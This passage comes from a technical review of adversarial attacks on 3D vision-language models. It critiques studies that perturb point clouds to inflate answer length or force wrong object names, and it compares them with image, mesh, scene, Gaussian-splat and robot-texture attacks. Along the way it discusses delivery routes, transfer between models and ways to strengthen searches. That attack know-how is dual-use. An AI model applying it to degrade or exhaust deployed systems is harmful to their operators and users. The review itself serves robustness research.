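On single objects, the semantic mask adds almost nothing over a random one. The random mask achieved 90% of the semantic mask's increase in answer length, and its answers took more time and energy, which the attack is meant to use up. As with the gradient projection, one unusually long answer could account for the whole three-token difference. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the semantic mask's performance here as superior. They don't report this comparison on Objaverse, where their attack had its largest effect.

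The gap on ScanQA is wide enough to take more seriously. The semantic mask lengthened answers by 69 tokens on average and the random mask by 47. Sun and colleagues explain that a random mask is likely to hit the few critical regions of a simple object but miss them in a cluttered room. This explanation doesn't quite work, because if 50 of 512 groups matter and a mask selects half of all groups at random, it will usually include between 18 and 32 of them, whether the cloud shows a chair or a room. A better explanation may be that nearly every group on a chair contains information about the chair, so it hardly matters which half the attack moves, whereas many groups in a room contain only floor or wall.

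Even the ScanQA result is uncertain. Sun and colleagues don't state which model they attacked, how many scenes they used or how they drew the random mask. If they used 100 scenes and answers were capped at the usual 2,048 tokens, a single answer that reached the cap would raise the average by about 20 tokens, almost the whole gap. The two masks may also have left different numbers of points free to perturb. Point-cloud tokens chosen at random scatter over the scene and free more points than clustered tokens, whereas choosing points at random could free exactly half of them. A fair comparison would use several random masks, each freeing as many points as the semantic mask.

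### Whether a large norm means a part matters

The mask's formula ranks tokens only by their norm, which measures the model's state on one clean input. Sun and colleagues write that the mask uses "gradient guidance" to find the features with the "highest causal weight in visual token formation", but the formula contains no gradient. Showing that a part has causal weight requires changing or removing it and checking how the answer changes. The saliency score in HiT-ADV has at least some support of this kind, from experiments that deleted high-scoring points.

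The choice of the last layer is also odd, because in PointLLM the final state of a point token does not affect the answer. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the language model converts the final state at each position into probabilities for the next token. At the end of the prompt, that token is the first word of the answer, but at a point token it is the next item of the input, which is already known, so the prediction goes unused. While writing the answer, the model uses the point tokens' states from before the last layer has finished, not their final states. Sun and colleagues chose the last layer because its activations contribute directly to the next-token prediction, but that prediction matters only at positions where the model is predicting the answer.

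The norm could still indicate importance, since each final state builds on earlier ones that do affect the answer, but studies of image models give reasons for doubt. In *SinkPruner*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the 1% of image tokens with the largest norms in the vision encoder. These tokens mostly came from plain background such as sky and walls, and were so alike that the researchers replaced them with their average. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model makes little use of such tokens.

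*See What You Are Told* (2025) examined the language model itself, which is closer to what the semantic mask measures. Among the image tokens that received the most attention, those unrelated to the word in question had extremely large values in a few components of their states, and the related ones did not. Such values also make a token's norm large. These studies show that a large norm can mark a token the model makes little use of. They can't establish whether this holds for Inflate3D, because none of them measured point tokens after the last layer and a single object has no background such as sky.

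On ScanQA, the semantic mask did better than a random one. It should have done worse if large norms mainly marked floors and walls, so the norm may partly indicate where a scene is vulnerable, even if it doesn't measure importance directly.

Sun and colleagues' pictures show the mask covering chair legs and aircraft wings, but this adds little because a mask that covers about half of an aircraft will nearly always include much of the wings. It would be more informative to attack the half of the tokens with the smallest norms. Feng and colleagues ran a similar control on the patches with the lowest scores. If attacking the small-norm half of a chair lengthened answers just as much, ranking tokens by norm would be irrelevant for single objects. Deleting each half in turn from a clean cloud would then show which half the model needs to name the object.

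## How the attacks compare with adversarial images

Most research on attacking vision-language models uses images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compares 65 studies, 58 of which involve images or video. More than half of the 65 assume black-box access, whereas both studies of 3D vision-language models compute their perturbations from the model's gradients.

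Liu and Cheung conclude that 3D VLMs resist targeted attacks better than image models do. That conclusion is hard to assess because images and point clouds differ in ways that affect both the attacker's search and the model.

### Pixel grids and sampled surfaces

An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. A cloud of 8,192 points has 24,576 coordinates, about a sixth as many. The number matters because small changes add up. Suppose a model's preference for a word depends on its n inputs in a simple linear way, with weight wᵢ on input i. An attacker who can change every input by up to ε can shift that preference by as much as

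ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|)

In a linear model where every weight is 0.001 and ε is 0.03, the attack can shift the output by at most 4.5 for the image and 0.74 for the point cloud. Real models aren't linear, and one coordinate may well matter more than one colour value, so this is only a reason to expect that image attacks need less change to each input value.

Gao and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 levels, which is about 3% of the range. Sun and colleagues let each point move by up to 0.1 along each axis, which is 5% of the width of the unit sphere. The percentages are similar, but a shift of 0.1 moves a point past several of its neighbours.

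Random noise gives a rough idea of how much each budget disturbs a model. In Gao and colleagues' tests on four image models and two datasets, noise changed the average answer length by less than 9% in seven of the eight cases and by 17% in the other. Noise within Sun and colleagues' limit lengthened PointLLM's answers by 4% on Objaverse, but by about half on ModelNet40, whose shapes are uncoloured. The geometric budget therefore seems looser than the image budget, at least for uncoloured shapes.

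Image attacks can also work with much smaller budgets. On the image model BLIP-2, an attack with a budget of 2 levels made the captions ten times as long as normal. Raising the budget from 8 levels to 32 lengthened the captions by only another 27%, but more than quadrupled a learned score of how different the original and altered pictures look. Neither 3D study reports a comparable perceptual score.

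An image model typically cuts the picture into fixed squares, whereas Point-BERT's groups change as the points move. On a unit sphere with 8,192 points, a group of 32 neighbours covers a disc of radius about 0.125. If the centre stays still and the other points slide 0.02 in random directions, about three of the 32 leave the group and others replace them. If they slide 0.1, about half leave.

The choice of centres is even less stable, because a shift that changes the tenth centre can change every centre after it. The attack can recompute the gradient at each step, but only for the current groups.

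### Choosing the model's answer

Untargeted attacks work on both point-cloud and image models. Liu and Cheung's attack on point-cloud models succeeded in 70% to 94% of cases. Gao and colleagues designed their image attack only to make captions longer, but it also made them less accurate. On photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, between 11% and 24% of the objects mentioned in ordinary captions weren't in the picture, depending on the model. The attack raised this share to between 47% and 80%.

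The large difference is in targeted attacks, which succeeded on only 12% to 21% of objects in Liu and Cheung's main test. They describe targeted attacks on image models as "often highly effective", citing a 2023 paper that Cheung co-wrote with Yunqing Zhao and others. That paper showed that images made for targeted attacks could carry over from one model to another. Liu and Cheung didn't attack an image model themselves.

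Newer results support the contrast. In *Forbid Your Attention*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked six open image models with full access to their gradients and a budget of 8 levels. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, produced the exact target text in 59% to 68% of cases, while their own attack did so in 85% to 90%. They also succeeded in 49% to 65% of cases against five closed models from 2024 and 2025, using only the text of the replies and at most 100 queries per image.

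The scoring rules don't explain the gap. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) also count a targeted attack as successful only if the answer matches the target text exactly. Liu and Cheung require only the right category, which should be easier.

Some of the numbers in *Forbid Your Attention* look doubtful, however. For four of the six open models, the new attack's results on two datasets are identical to the last digit on all three measures. That can hardly be a coincidence, so some entries may be copies. On the third dataset, the new attack scored between 85% and 90% and APGD scored between 59% and 64%, which are still several times the 3D rates.

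The attack's design is also relevant to point clouds. The attack splits the image into waves and keeps only their phase, which determines where the crests fall and so where the edges are. It then confines the perturbation to the 20% of pixels where this edge information is strongest. In a test without the attack's other additions, this restriction raised the targeted success rate from 47–55% to 74–81%.

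Restricting a perfect attack to selected pixels can't make it stronger, because an attacker who can change every pixel can also change only those. The unrestricted search must therefore have missed many perturbations that would have worked. On images, a weak optimiser can lower targeted success by more than 25 percentage points, which is a reason to be cautious about low success rates on point clouds.

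### Making the answer longer

Inflate3D's best result, a 6.45-fold increase in length, looks close to the 7.87-fold and 8.56-fold increases that Gao and colleagues report for their image attack, Verbose Images. But Sun and colleagues' figure is for one model on one dataset, while the image figures compare lengths averaged over four models. The individual models differ enormously:

| Attack and model | Language model | Clean tokens | Attacked tokens | Growth |
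|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflate3D, PointLLM | Vicuna, 7 billion | 19.8 | 127.5 | 6.45× |
| Verbose Images, InstructBLIP | Vicuna, 7 billion | 63.8 | 140.4 | 2.2× |
| Verbose Images, MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna, 7 billion | 45.3 | 321.4 | 7.1× |
| Verbose Images, BLIP-2 | OPT, 2.7 billion | 8.8 | 226.7 | 25.7× |
| Verbose Images, BLIP | BLIP's own text decoder | 10.0 | 318.7 | 31.8× |

The image results are for MS-COCO, and the PointLLM result is for Objaverse. Among the three models that use Vicuna, one image model's answers doubled in length and the other's grew sevenfold, with PointLLM's increase in between. The type of input therefore can't be the only factor.

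Gao and colleagues gave the image attack an advantage by running 1,000 optimisation steps, ten times as many as Sun and colleagues, but limited it by capping answers at 512 tokens rather than 2,048. They also used a third loss, which Inflate3D lacks, to make the model's internal states vary more from one token to the next. On BLIP-2, their attack produced captions of 151 to 178 tokens with any two of the losses and 227 tokens with all three.

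NICGSlowDown, an older captioning attack, had only a marginal effect on 3D VLMs when Sun and colleagues used it for comparison. In Gao and colleagues' tests on image models, it lengthened BLIP's captions from 10 tokens to 179 and InstructBLIP's from 64 to 94. The attack may transfer badly to point clouds or need more than 100 steps.

Newer image attacks lengthen outputs much more. In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model is far more likely to stop after punctuation than after an adjective. Their first loss therefore suppresses the end token most strongly after the kinds of token that usually precede it. Their second loss shrinks the model's internal states, which tends to make it repeat itself. This second loss does almost the opposite of Gao and colleagues' third loss. The attack regularly made models generate text up to their length limits, and with looser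 limits they produced up to 367 times the normal number of tokens.

That figure isn't directly comparable with Inflate3D's either, because Sun and colleagues chose their mask size partly to avoid gibberish, while Fu and colleagues deliberately cause repetition. An attack is easier when the output can loop than when it must be readable paragraphs.

Growth factors also depend on how much a model normally writes. The black-box attack *ChronoPatch* beat Verbose Images in seven of eight comparisons, although it uses only the model's final replies and Verbose Images uses gradients. Its largest increase in response time was 293%, a factor of 3.9, on InternVL3, where the attacked answers were close to the 1,024-token cap. If time grew in proportion to length, the clean answers were about 260 tokens long, so no attack could have made them much more than four times as long under that cap. Adding 260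 tokens to PointLLM's usual 20 would give a growth factor of 14.

*An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) criticises earlier image attacks on grounds that also apply to Inflate3D. These attacks lower the end token's probability instead of optimising length directly, and they use probabilities from a single pass through the model. As with the caption attack, those probabilities may no longer apply once the perturbation changes an early word. This could be one reason many of PointLLM's answers stayed near their normal length while others grew enormously.

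### Liu and Cheung's explanation for the targeted failures

Liu and Cheung attribute the low success rates of targeted attacks to the point encoder. They describe its feature space as "irregular and non-smooth", meaning that small movements of the points don't lead steadily towards the features of another object. They support this with two experiments on the targeted caption attack.

In the first, they removed all limits on the perturbation and compared two ways of attacking. One moved the points as usual. The other left the cloud alone and changed the encoder's output directly, which a real attacker can't do by altering a file. In the second experiment, they moved points again but compared region selection alone with selection plus smoothing. These were the success rates, in per cent:

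| Model and dataset | Features, no limit | Points, no limit | Points, selection | Points, selection and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, ModelNet40 | 48.9 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 8.2 |
| PointLLM, Objaverse | 76.9 | 20.4 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| GPT4Point, ModelNet40 | 67.6 | 20.2 | 18.1 | 10.3 |
| GPT4Point, Objaverse | 84.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 14.9 |

Changing the features worked three to four times as often as moving the points. This part of the argument convincingly shows that the language model can produce the target's name when it receives suitable features, so the difficulty must lie in getting the encoder to output them.

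PointLLM's encoder outputs 196,992 numbers for each object, eight times as many as the cloud has coordinates. An attacker who sets these numbers directly can choose combinations that no point cloud would produce. Even a perfectly smooth encoder could not produce most combinations, so some gap between the two columns is expected and does not show that the encoder is irregular. Nobody has measured how large the gap would be for an image encoder under the same conditions.

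Smoothing cut attack success roughly in half on PointLLM, but by less than a third on GPT4Point with Objaverse. In Liu and Cheung's explanation, smoothing makes neighbouring points move together, which stops them from following their own gradients. If the best moves for two neighbours are 0.05 up and 0.03 down, and smoothing weights them equally, each moves 0.01 up and most of the intended change is lost.

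Image attacks rarely have this problem, because two adjacent pixels can change in opposite directions and, within a budget of 8 levels, produce only faint grain. In a point cloud, the same pattern makes the surface rough. The smoothing result therefore helps explain why a targeted attack that also has to look natural is harder in 3D, but not why the attack fails without smoothing.

### An attacker with no limits

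The more revealing column is the one for points without any limit. An attacker who can put 8,192 points anywhere can simply arrange them as the target object. To turn a mug x into a guitar x_tar, the perturbation is

δ = x_tar − x

The model then receives the guitar's cloud and should call it a guitar. PointLLM correctly names just over half of the ModelNet40 objects, which are all black. If the targets are no harder than average, this crude substitution should therefore succeed about half the time, compared with 16.0% for the optimiser.

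The Objaverse result is slightly less clear because the attack doesn't change colours, so a guitar made from a red mug's points would be red. That might sometimes confuse the model, but colour alone seems unlikely to explain why the attack succeeded only 20.4% of the time, since PointLLM names about half or more of Objaverse objects correctly.

Perturbations that work therefore exist for far more objects than the attack solved, and the low success rate shows that the search failed to find them. The rate can't show that the model is robust, because a robust model should answer "guitar" when given a guitar. In this test, a perfect search would succeed 100% of the time even against a perfect model, and that would not indicate a weakness in the model.

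This also affects the main targeted results. Removing every limit raised the caption attack's success by only three to seven points over the main test, where the search had to balance success against distortion. If the optimiser misses most solutions when there are no limits, it probably also misses those with little distortion. The 12% to 21% success rate in the main test is a lower bound on what a targeted attacker could achieve, and a better search might raise it a lot or only a little.

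### Why the search may have failed

The irregular feature space could explain why the same gradients worked so well for untargeted attacks and so poorly for targeted ones. The discrete grouping of points could also explain it, even if the learned features play no part. Moving points by 0.1 replaces half of a group's members, and turning a mug into a guitar moves most points much farther than that, so the groups change many times along the way. Each change can cancel the progress that the gradient predicted. This hinders an untargeted attack much less, because an unexpected jump in the features is as likely to help it as a planned one.

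The search may also have taken too few steps or moved the points too little. Liu and Cheung don't state how many steps they used in the search without limits, or how far the points moved. Their main search ran up to 1,000 steps per object and still mostly failed, which makes a shortage of steps a less likely explanation. The strongest attack in *Forbid Your Attention* used up to 2,000 steps per image, only twice as many.

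The kind of step may matter more than the number of steps. Liu and Cheung's printed procedure multiplies the raw gradient by 0.01, while the image attacks use only the gradient's sign, so their steps have a fixed size. Where the loss is nearly flat, raw-gradient steps become tiny and the search can stall. The points ended up far from the original surface in the main targeted attacks, so the search didn't stall completely, but it may have stopped finding useful directions.

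The encoder's limited training may also explain the irregularity. As Liu and Cheung point out, 3D datasets are far smaller than image datasets. PointLLM's encoder learned from 660,000 objects, and presumably very few had shapes halfway between two kinds of object, such as a mug and a guitar. The encoder may respond almost arbitrarily to such shapes, leaving the attacker without a usable direction. This is close to Liu and Cheung's explanation, but it would mean that more data could reduce the irregularity, rather than that the irregularity is a property of 3D models in general.

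The smaller number of coordinates is a weak explanation here. It could make an attack harder when the size of the perturbation is tightly limited, as in the linear example, but without a limit each coordinate can change as much as necessary.

### Separating the causes

An experiment could start from a known solution. It would take a mug and a guitar that the model names correctly, pair their points so that the total distance between partners is small, and move the mug's points towards their partners in 100 equal stages, recording the loss for the target "guitar" at each stage. If the loss falls steadily, there is an easy route and the optimiser should have found something like it. If the loss stays flat until the shape is nearly a guitar, the gradients near the mug contain little useful information, as Liu and Cheung suggest.

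To find out whether grouping is responsible, one could replace the ordinary gradient with an estimate from trial runs. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *VLMInferSlow*, did this for an image attack because they assumed no access to the model's gradients. Starting from a perturbation δ, they tried 2q random directions μᵢ, in opposite pairs, and combined the results:

gradient ≈ (1 / 2qη) · sum over i of μᵢ L(δ + ημᵢ)

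Here η is the size of the trial steps and L is the quantity being optimised. The estimate can detect a jump in the loss that an ordinary gradient misses. Suppose the loss is 1 until a point has moved forward 0.05 and joined a new group, and 0 after that. At the starting position the ordinary gradient is 0, so the point does not move. A trial step of 0.1 forward gives a loss of 0, and the same step backward gives a loss of 1. The estimate is (0 − 1) / 0.2 = −5, which shows that moving forward lowers the loss.

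Researchers could then run the targeted attack with both kinds of gradient, with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and with encoders of the same design trained on different numbers of objects. If estimated gradients raise the success rate, the jumps between groups were probably an obstacle. If extra steps raise it, the search was too short. If it rises mainly with the amount of training data, the learned features are the more likely cause. Estimating gradients for 24,576 coordinates would take many trial runs, but using the feature attack would reduce the computation because it needs only the encoder and projector. Wang and colleagues warn that sharp changes in the loss can still cause problems for estimated gradients.

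None of these tests would show that the problem is specific to 3D. One could test that with LLaVA, an image model that also uses Vicuna, by giving it pictures of the same objects with the same target captions and comparing the effect of changing its encoder's features with that of changing the pixels. If the gap were as wide as in Liu and Cheung's first experiment, that experiment would not be evidence of anything specific to point clouds.

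## Other models, scenes, meshes and real objects

In both studies of 3D VLMs, the attacker has full access to the model and controls the exact list of points it receives. An attacker outside the laboratory often lacks at least one of these advantages.

### Ways to deliver a perturbed shape

Sun and colleagues consider attacks through downloaded files. The attacker adds an altered 3D chair to a public collection, and someone later gives it to a model. The attacker doesn't know which model that will be, so the perturbation has to transfer between models. It also has to survive preprocessing by the user's software. If the file is a point cloud of the right size, the software may only centre and scale it. If the file is a mesh, the software samples a new set of points that the attacker can't predict.

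An attacker can also upload a file to an online service. The attacker then controls the points and can try repeatedly, but usually sees only the answers. Long answers cost the provider money if it charges a flat fee, but the attacker pays for them if it charges by the token. A wrong name for an object does harm only if someone else relies on it, for example when a shop automatically labels its sellers' 3D models.

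An attacker can control a physical object's shape and paint, but not the points in its scan. Those depend on the scanner, which adds measurement errors and misses surfaces outside its view. The attack must therefore work across many different scans of the same object, and the object must be possible to manufacture.

### Transfer between 3D vision-language models

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues gave three other models the objects they had altered to attack PointLLM. These are the average answer lengths in tokens, with their results for clean objects, random noise and direct attacks on each model:

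| Model and dataset | Clean | Noise | Altered for PointLLM | Altered for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-3D, Objaverse | 27.84 | 12.98 | 70.06 | 74.71 |
| GreenPLM, Objaverse | 16.52 | 16.25 | 46.51 | 41.48 |
| X-InstructBLIP, Objaverse | 16.87 | 11.86 | 19.38 | 39.03 |
| MiniGPT-3D, ModelNet40 | 11.34 | 13.00 | 61.01 | 65.87 |
| GreenPLM, ModelNet40 | 13.69 | 16.69 | 59.48 | 35.58 |
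| X-InstructBLIP, ModelNet40 | 10.04 | 7.91 | 12.84 | 32.85 |

On Objaverse, the transferred perturbations made MiniGPT-3D's answers 2.5 times as long as normal and GreenPLM's 2.8 times. On ModelNet40, the factors were 5.4 and 4.3, both higher than the 3.1 for PointLLM itself. Noise of the same maximum size had far less effect, so the calculated pattern must matter.

Unexpectedly, the attack computed on PointLLM worked better on GreenPLM than the one computed on GreenPLM itself. Both had the same budget, so the direct attack must have missed stronger perturbations, or its mask froze points that had to move. GreenPLM is therefore less robust than the direct attack suggested, which further weakens the claim that its lightweight architecture protects it.

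X-InstructBLIP's answers grew by only 15% on Objaverse and 28% on ModelNet40. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its "distinct cross-modal alignment mechanism", and attribute the attack's success on the other two models to structural similarity. Their own descriptions of the models don't support this explanation. X-InstructBLIP is the closest of the three to PointLLM, with a Point-BERT encoder trained by the ULIP-2 method, the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and the same prompt. The attack transferred to GreenPLM even though its encoder and language model are different from PointLLM's.

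The main difference between PointLLM and X-InstructBLIP is that X-InstructBLIP has a Q-Former, but a Q-Former alone is not enough to block the attack. MiniGPT-3D was badly affected even though its Q-Former, like X-InstructBLIP's, started from BLIP-2's weights.

The encoders' weights could matter more than their design. PointLLM uses a version of Point-BERT retrained to handle colour, so X-InstructBLIP's version may respond differently to the same shifts. X-InstructBLIP may also tend to write short answers, since even the direct attack produced answers of only 33 to 39 tokens. Measuring how far the altered objects move each encoder's output could distinguish these explanations. If X-InstructBLIP's encoder output moves as much as PointLLM's, the resistance comes from a later part of the model.

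The transferred perturbations had some effect on X-InstructBLIP, producing answers about 60% longer than noise did. Noise itself shortened the model's answers. The perturbations may also have changed the content of the answers, but Sun and colleagues didn't measure that. Liu and Cheung leave black-box attacks to future work, so it is unknown whether perturbations that make one 3D VLM misname an object do the same to another.

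### Transfer between classifiers

Researchers have studied transfer more thoroughly on point-cloud classifiers. A recent attack called CoSA, from Keke Tang's group, tries to avoid exploiting the quirks of a single model by changing only broad features of the shape. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each cloud into a short vector and then rebuilds the cloud from it. For each category they find five typical vectors, called prototypes, and approximate the object as a blend of them. The attack then changes the prototypes:

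z′ = (D + UΓ)α

The columns of D are the prototypes, and α contains their weights in the blend. U contains three directions shared by all the prototypes, and Γ determines how far each prototype moves along each direction. If an object is 0.7 of one prototype and 0.3 of another, and the two prototypes move by 2 and −1 along one direction, the object moves by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 in that direction. The autoencoder turns the new vector z′ back into a point cloud, and the attack clips every shift to the budget.

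On ModelNet40, with a perturbation budget of 0.18, CoSA perturbations computed on PointNet fooled DGCNN 55.1% of the time, the transformer PCT 48.8% and the state-space model PointMamba 62.7%. An older attack, 3D-Adv, succeeded between 1.3% and 4.9% of the time. Across all pairs of different models, CoSA's success rate ranged from 33.2% to 74.3%.

Nampoothiry and colleagues report lower rates for Topo-ADV with the same budget. It reached 22.9% from PointNet to DGCNN and 21.2% from DGCNN to PointNet, where CoSA reached 39.7%. The two papers give identical figures for several older attacks, so the comparison is probably fair.

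Most of CoSA's advantage comes from the prototypes. Success on DGCNN was 52.3% with the prototypes alone, compared with 32.2% with the three shared directions but no prototypes. Tang and colleagues conclude that the prototypes keep the perturbation tied to features that all the models recognise. But a blend of five typical chairs may lack the details of the actual chair, so a classifier might misclassify it even before the attack changes anything. Rebuilding the blend without a perturbation and classifying the result would show how many of the errors come from this missing detail.

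CoSA's rates would be useful to someone who publishes many altered files and needs only some of them to work. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of categories, and a small change can change its answer when an object is near the boundary between two of them. The results don't show how often a language model would give a wrong description in its own words.

### Different numbers of points

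Sun and colleagues also attacked PointLLM with fewer points per object. The average answer lengths in tokens were:

| Points | Objaverse | ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 52.10 | 46.38 |
| 4,096 | 140.71 | 45.91 |
| 8,192 | 127.52 | 45.90 |

They attribute the drop at 2,048 points on Objaverse to the loss of fine detail, and the stable results on ModelNet40 to its simpler shapes. They call 4,096 points an optimal trade-off, but it leads 8,192 by about 1,300 tokens across 100 objects, a gap that one very long answer could explain. The experiment also lacks clean answer lengths at the two lower densities, so the growth factors there are unknown.

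The 50% semantic mask is also much less restrictive at low density. If PointLLM still makes 512 groups of 32 points, each point in a cloud of 2,048 belongs to eight groups on average. A random half of the groups would then free over 99% of the points, compared with about 75% in a cloud of 8,192.

This experiment shows that an attacker who knows the point density can compute an effective perturbation for it, but not that a perturbation computed for 8,192 points still works after the user's software reduces the cloud to 2,048. That reduction removes three quarters of the shifted points and groups the rest with different neighbours. A test would compute the perturbation once, resample the altered cloud several times and report the model's answers for each sample.

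### Why meshes are harder to attack

If an attacker applies shifts computed for 8,192 points to a mesh, any shift along the surface is lost because it doesn't change the surface.

A mesh can preserve a shift off the surface only as a bump. On a unit sphere, each of the 8,192 points represents a patch about 0.04 across. The attacker could raise a small cone over this patch, with its tip where the shifted point should be. When the user's software samples the mesh again, the patch gets one new point on average, but there is a 37% chance that it gets none. A point that lands on a shallow cone will be a third of the way up on average, so a shift of 0.03 becomes about 0.01, in a slightly different place. The same happens to neighbouring points, so most of a pattern that depended on the exact position of every point is lost.

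An attack designed for meshes has to move the vertices instead. A point sampled from a triangle is a weighted average of its corners:

p = a v₁ + b v₂ + c v₃, where a + b + c = 1

If a = 0.5, raising the first corner by 0.1 raises the point by 0.05. An attacker can therefore calculate how moving each vertex affects the loss for one sample of points, then average the result over many random samples to find changes that tend to work wherever the points land.

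An attack that moves a mesh's vertices has less freedom than one that moves points. A cube can have as few as eight vertices, though the attacker can split its faces into smaller polygons without changing how it looks. Moving a vertex also moves every point on the surrounding polygons. This constraint would probably weaken the attack, as smoothing weakened Liu and Cheung's.

With a mesh, an attacker could also change the density of the point cloud, or add points inside the object, without altering the object's outward appearance. This is possible because a program that spreads points by area also puts them on polygons hidden inside the object, and puts twice as many on a polygon that appears twice. Neither study of 3D VLMs tests this attack.

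### Scenes

Many models that answer questions about whole rooms have no continuous path from the points to the answer. *3D-SceneQ* (Shan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example. Liu and Cheung acknowledge that their attacks are hard to extend to such models.

3D-SceneQ treats a room as a collection of objects and predicts a category for each. It passes the category names through a text model, compares them with the user's question and keeps the most relevant objects, at least half of the total. For each object, it also adds features that an image model extracts from photographs of the room, averaged over the object's points.

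Several of these steps give no useful gradient. A small shift in the points either leaves the label "chair" unchanged or replaces it with another. Whether an object makes the shortlist and which points belong to it also change abruptly. The features from photographs barely depend on the point file. Moving a point changes only which pixel the system matches to it, and if the system has already stored the features, the match stays the same.

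These breaks make the attack harder to calculate, but they don't make the model robust. If a small shift changes the label of the object in question from "chair" to "stool", that object might drop off the shortlist and never reach the language model. Sun and colleagues lengthened an unnamed model's answers about scanned rooms from ScanQA.

An attacker can also attack a system without gradients by querying it repeatedly. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (CVPR 2025), Liu and Hu attacked models that receive a scene and a description such as "the red chair in the middle" and return a box around the matching object. They assumed a hard-label setting, in which the attacker sees only the final box and no probabilities.

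The attack inserts an extra object, such as a bag or a bin, into the scene. It finds a flat surface near the object in the description, places the extra object there and matches its density to the rest of the scan. It then tries small random shifts of the extra object's points. A trial scores 1 if the model's box mostly overlaps the inserted object and −1 otherwise, and the attack moves the points in the directions that scored well. It runs 50 rounds of 100 trials, using about 200 scenes so that the same object will work in new rooms. That is 5,000 queries if each trial uses one scene and a million if each uses all 200. A commercial service might notice that many queries.

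All seven models became much less accurate. When the described object was the only one of its kind in the room, the best model, EDA, found it 85.8% of the time without the attack and 20.6% with it. The other six models' accuracy fell from 54–82% to 13–19%. Any wrong box counts as a miss, so these figures don't show how often the models chose the inserted object. They also combine the effects of adding an object right next to the target and shifting its points.

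When Liu and Hu resampled the scenes, the accuracy of three attacked models recovered by less than one percentage point. The added bin may explain this, because a whole extra object survives resampling even if the small shifts on its surface do not. Testing an unperturbed bin before and after resampling would separate the effect of the bin from that of the shifts.

The results show that a system can be vulnerable even if the attacker has no access to its gradients. Because these models return boxes rather than text, the results don't directly show that a 3D VLM would write a wrong answer.

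### Gaussian splats

Some downloadable 3D files are Gaussian splats, which differ from both meshes and ordinary point clouds. A Gaussian splat represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs, which software renders as an image from any viewpoint. Each blob's colour can change with the viewing direction, which reproduces effects such as reflections.

Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, hid false appearances in a scene that were visible only from certain angles. They rendered a car from above, used an image generator to make it look like road, and retrained the splat to match that picture from above and the original car from everywhere else. The altered scenes fooled several object detectors, and the attacker needed no access to the detectors.

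Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, instead added calculated noise to the photographs, 35 for each of eight objects, and built splats from them. The accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, fell from 95.4% to 12.5% on renders from the original camera positions and from 91.2% to 35.4% on renders from new positions. The smaller drop from new positions suggests that part of the noise works only from the angles it was calculated for, although there were only about six new views per object.

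Both attacks target models that look at rendered images. Their success says little about PointLLM, which never renders the object.

### Painted objects and robots

The best evidence from physical objects comes from vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) recoloured the surface of an object the robot had to handle. They kept the object's shape fixed and calculated a colour for each vertex of its mesh, concentrating on the moments that matter most to the task, such as the grasp.

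In simulation, OpenVLA failed 15.6% of one set of tasks with the normal object and 24.6% when the object had random noise on its surface. With the attack, it failed up to 96.7%, the most extreme result. The average failure rate of π0.5, the most resistant of the four models, rose from 2.8% to 71.2%.

The attack also transferred between models. Textures computed on OpenVLA made its close relative OpenVLA-OFT fail 62% to 71% of tasks, and made π0, a model from a different family, fail 35% to 44%.

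Chen and colleagues prepared their attack for a real-world test by averaging it over random changes in viewpoint, distance, brightness and blur, much as a mesh attack would have to average over random samples of points. They then 3D-printed the objects and gave them to a robot arm with one ordinary camera. The robot failed about 67% of the time.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres near the robot's target, which they left unaltered. In simulation, this Universal Adversarial Object lowered the average success rates of two models, RDT and Pi0, by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the difficulty of the tasks. In cluttered scenes with varying light, RDT's success rate fell from 33.5% to 2.1%.

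Some of this drop in success could come from having any unfamiliar ball on the table. Yang and colleagues mainly compared the patterned ball with no ball, but they also tried patterns calculated with only part of their loss function. The weakest of these lowered success by 8 to 12 points. A plain ball would probably do no more harm than that, so most of the effect must come from the pattern. On a real two-armed robot, the full pattern lowered average success by 25.6 points for RDT and 31.8 for Pi0.

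Neither attack alters the geometry of a point cloud. Chen and colleagues leave every vertex in place, and the ball keeps its shape. A model that takes only coordinates would receive the same input with or without the paint.

PointLLM also reads three colour values for each point, however, so a painted pattern could reach it. Paint would suit several delivery routes better than small bumps do, because it survives when software samples new points from a coloured mesh, and a colour printer can reproduce it. Liu and Cheung changed only positions, as did Sun and colleagues, so the effect of such a pattern on a 3D VLM is unknown.

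### Geometric attacks and real scans

Nobody appears to have manufactured a perturbed shape, scanned it and shown that a 3D VLM misreads the scan. Some digital experiments use real scans, including ScanQA's rooms and ScanObjectNN's objects, but the attacker changed the points after scanning. CoSA's transfer rates were mostly higher on ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40. Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 attack on classifiers by Tzungyu Tsai and others as evidence that adversarial objects can deceive models in real environments.

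The required precision is demanding but realistic. For an object that fits in a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, a typical shift of 0.02 in Sun and colleagues' attack is 2 millimetres, and the limit of 0.1 is 1 centimetre. A 3D printer can make bumps of that size. A good scanner at close range could measure them, but a depth camera across a room might not be accurate enough to detect them.

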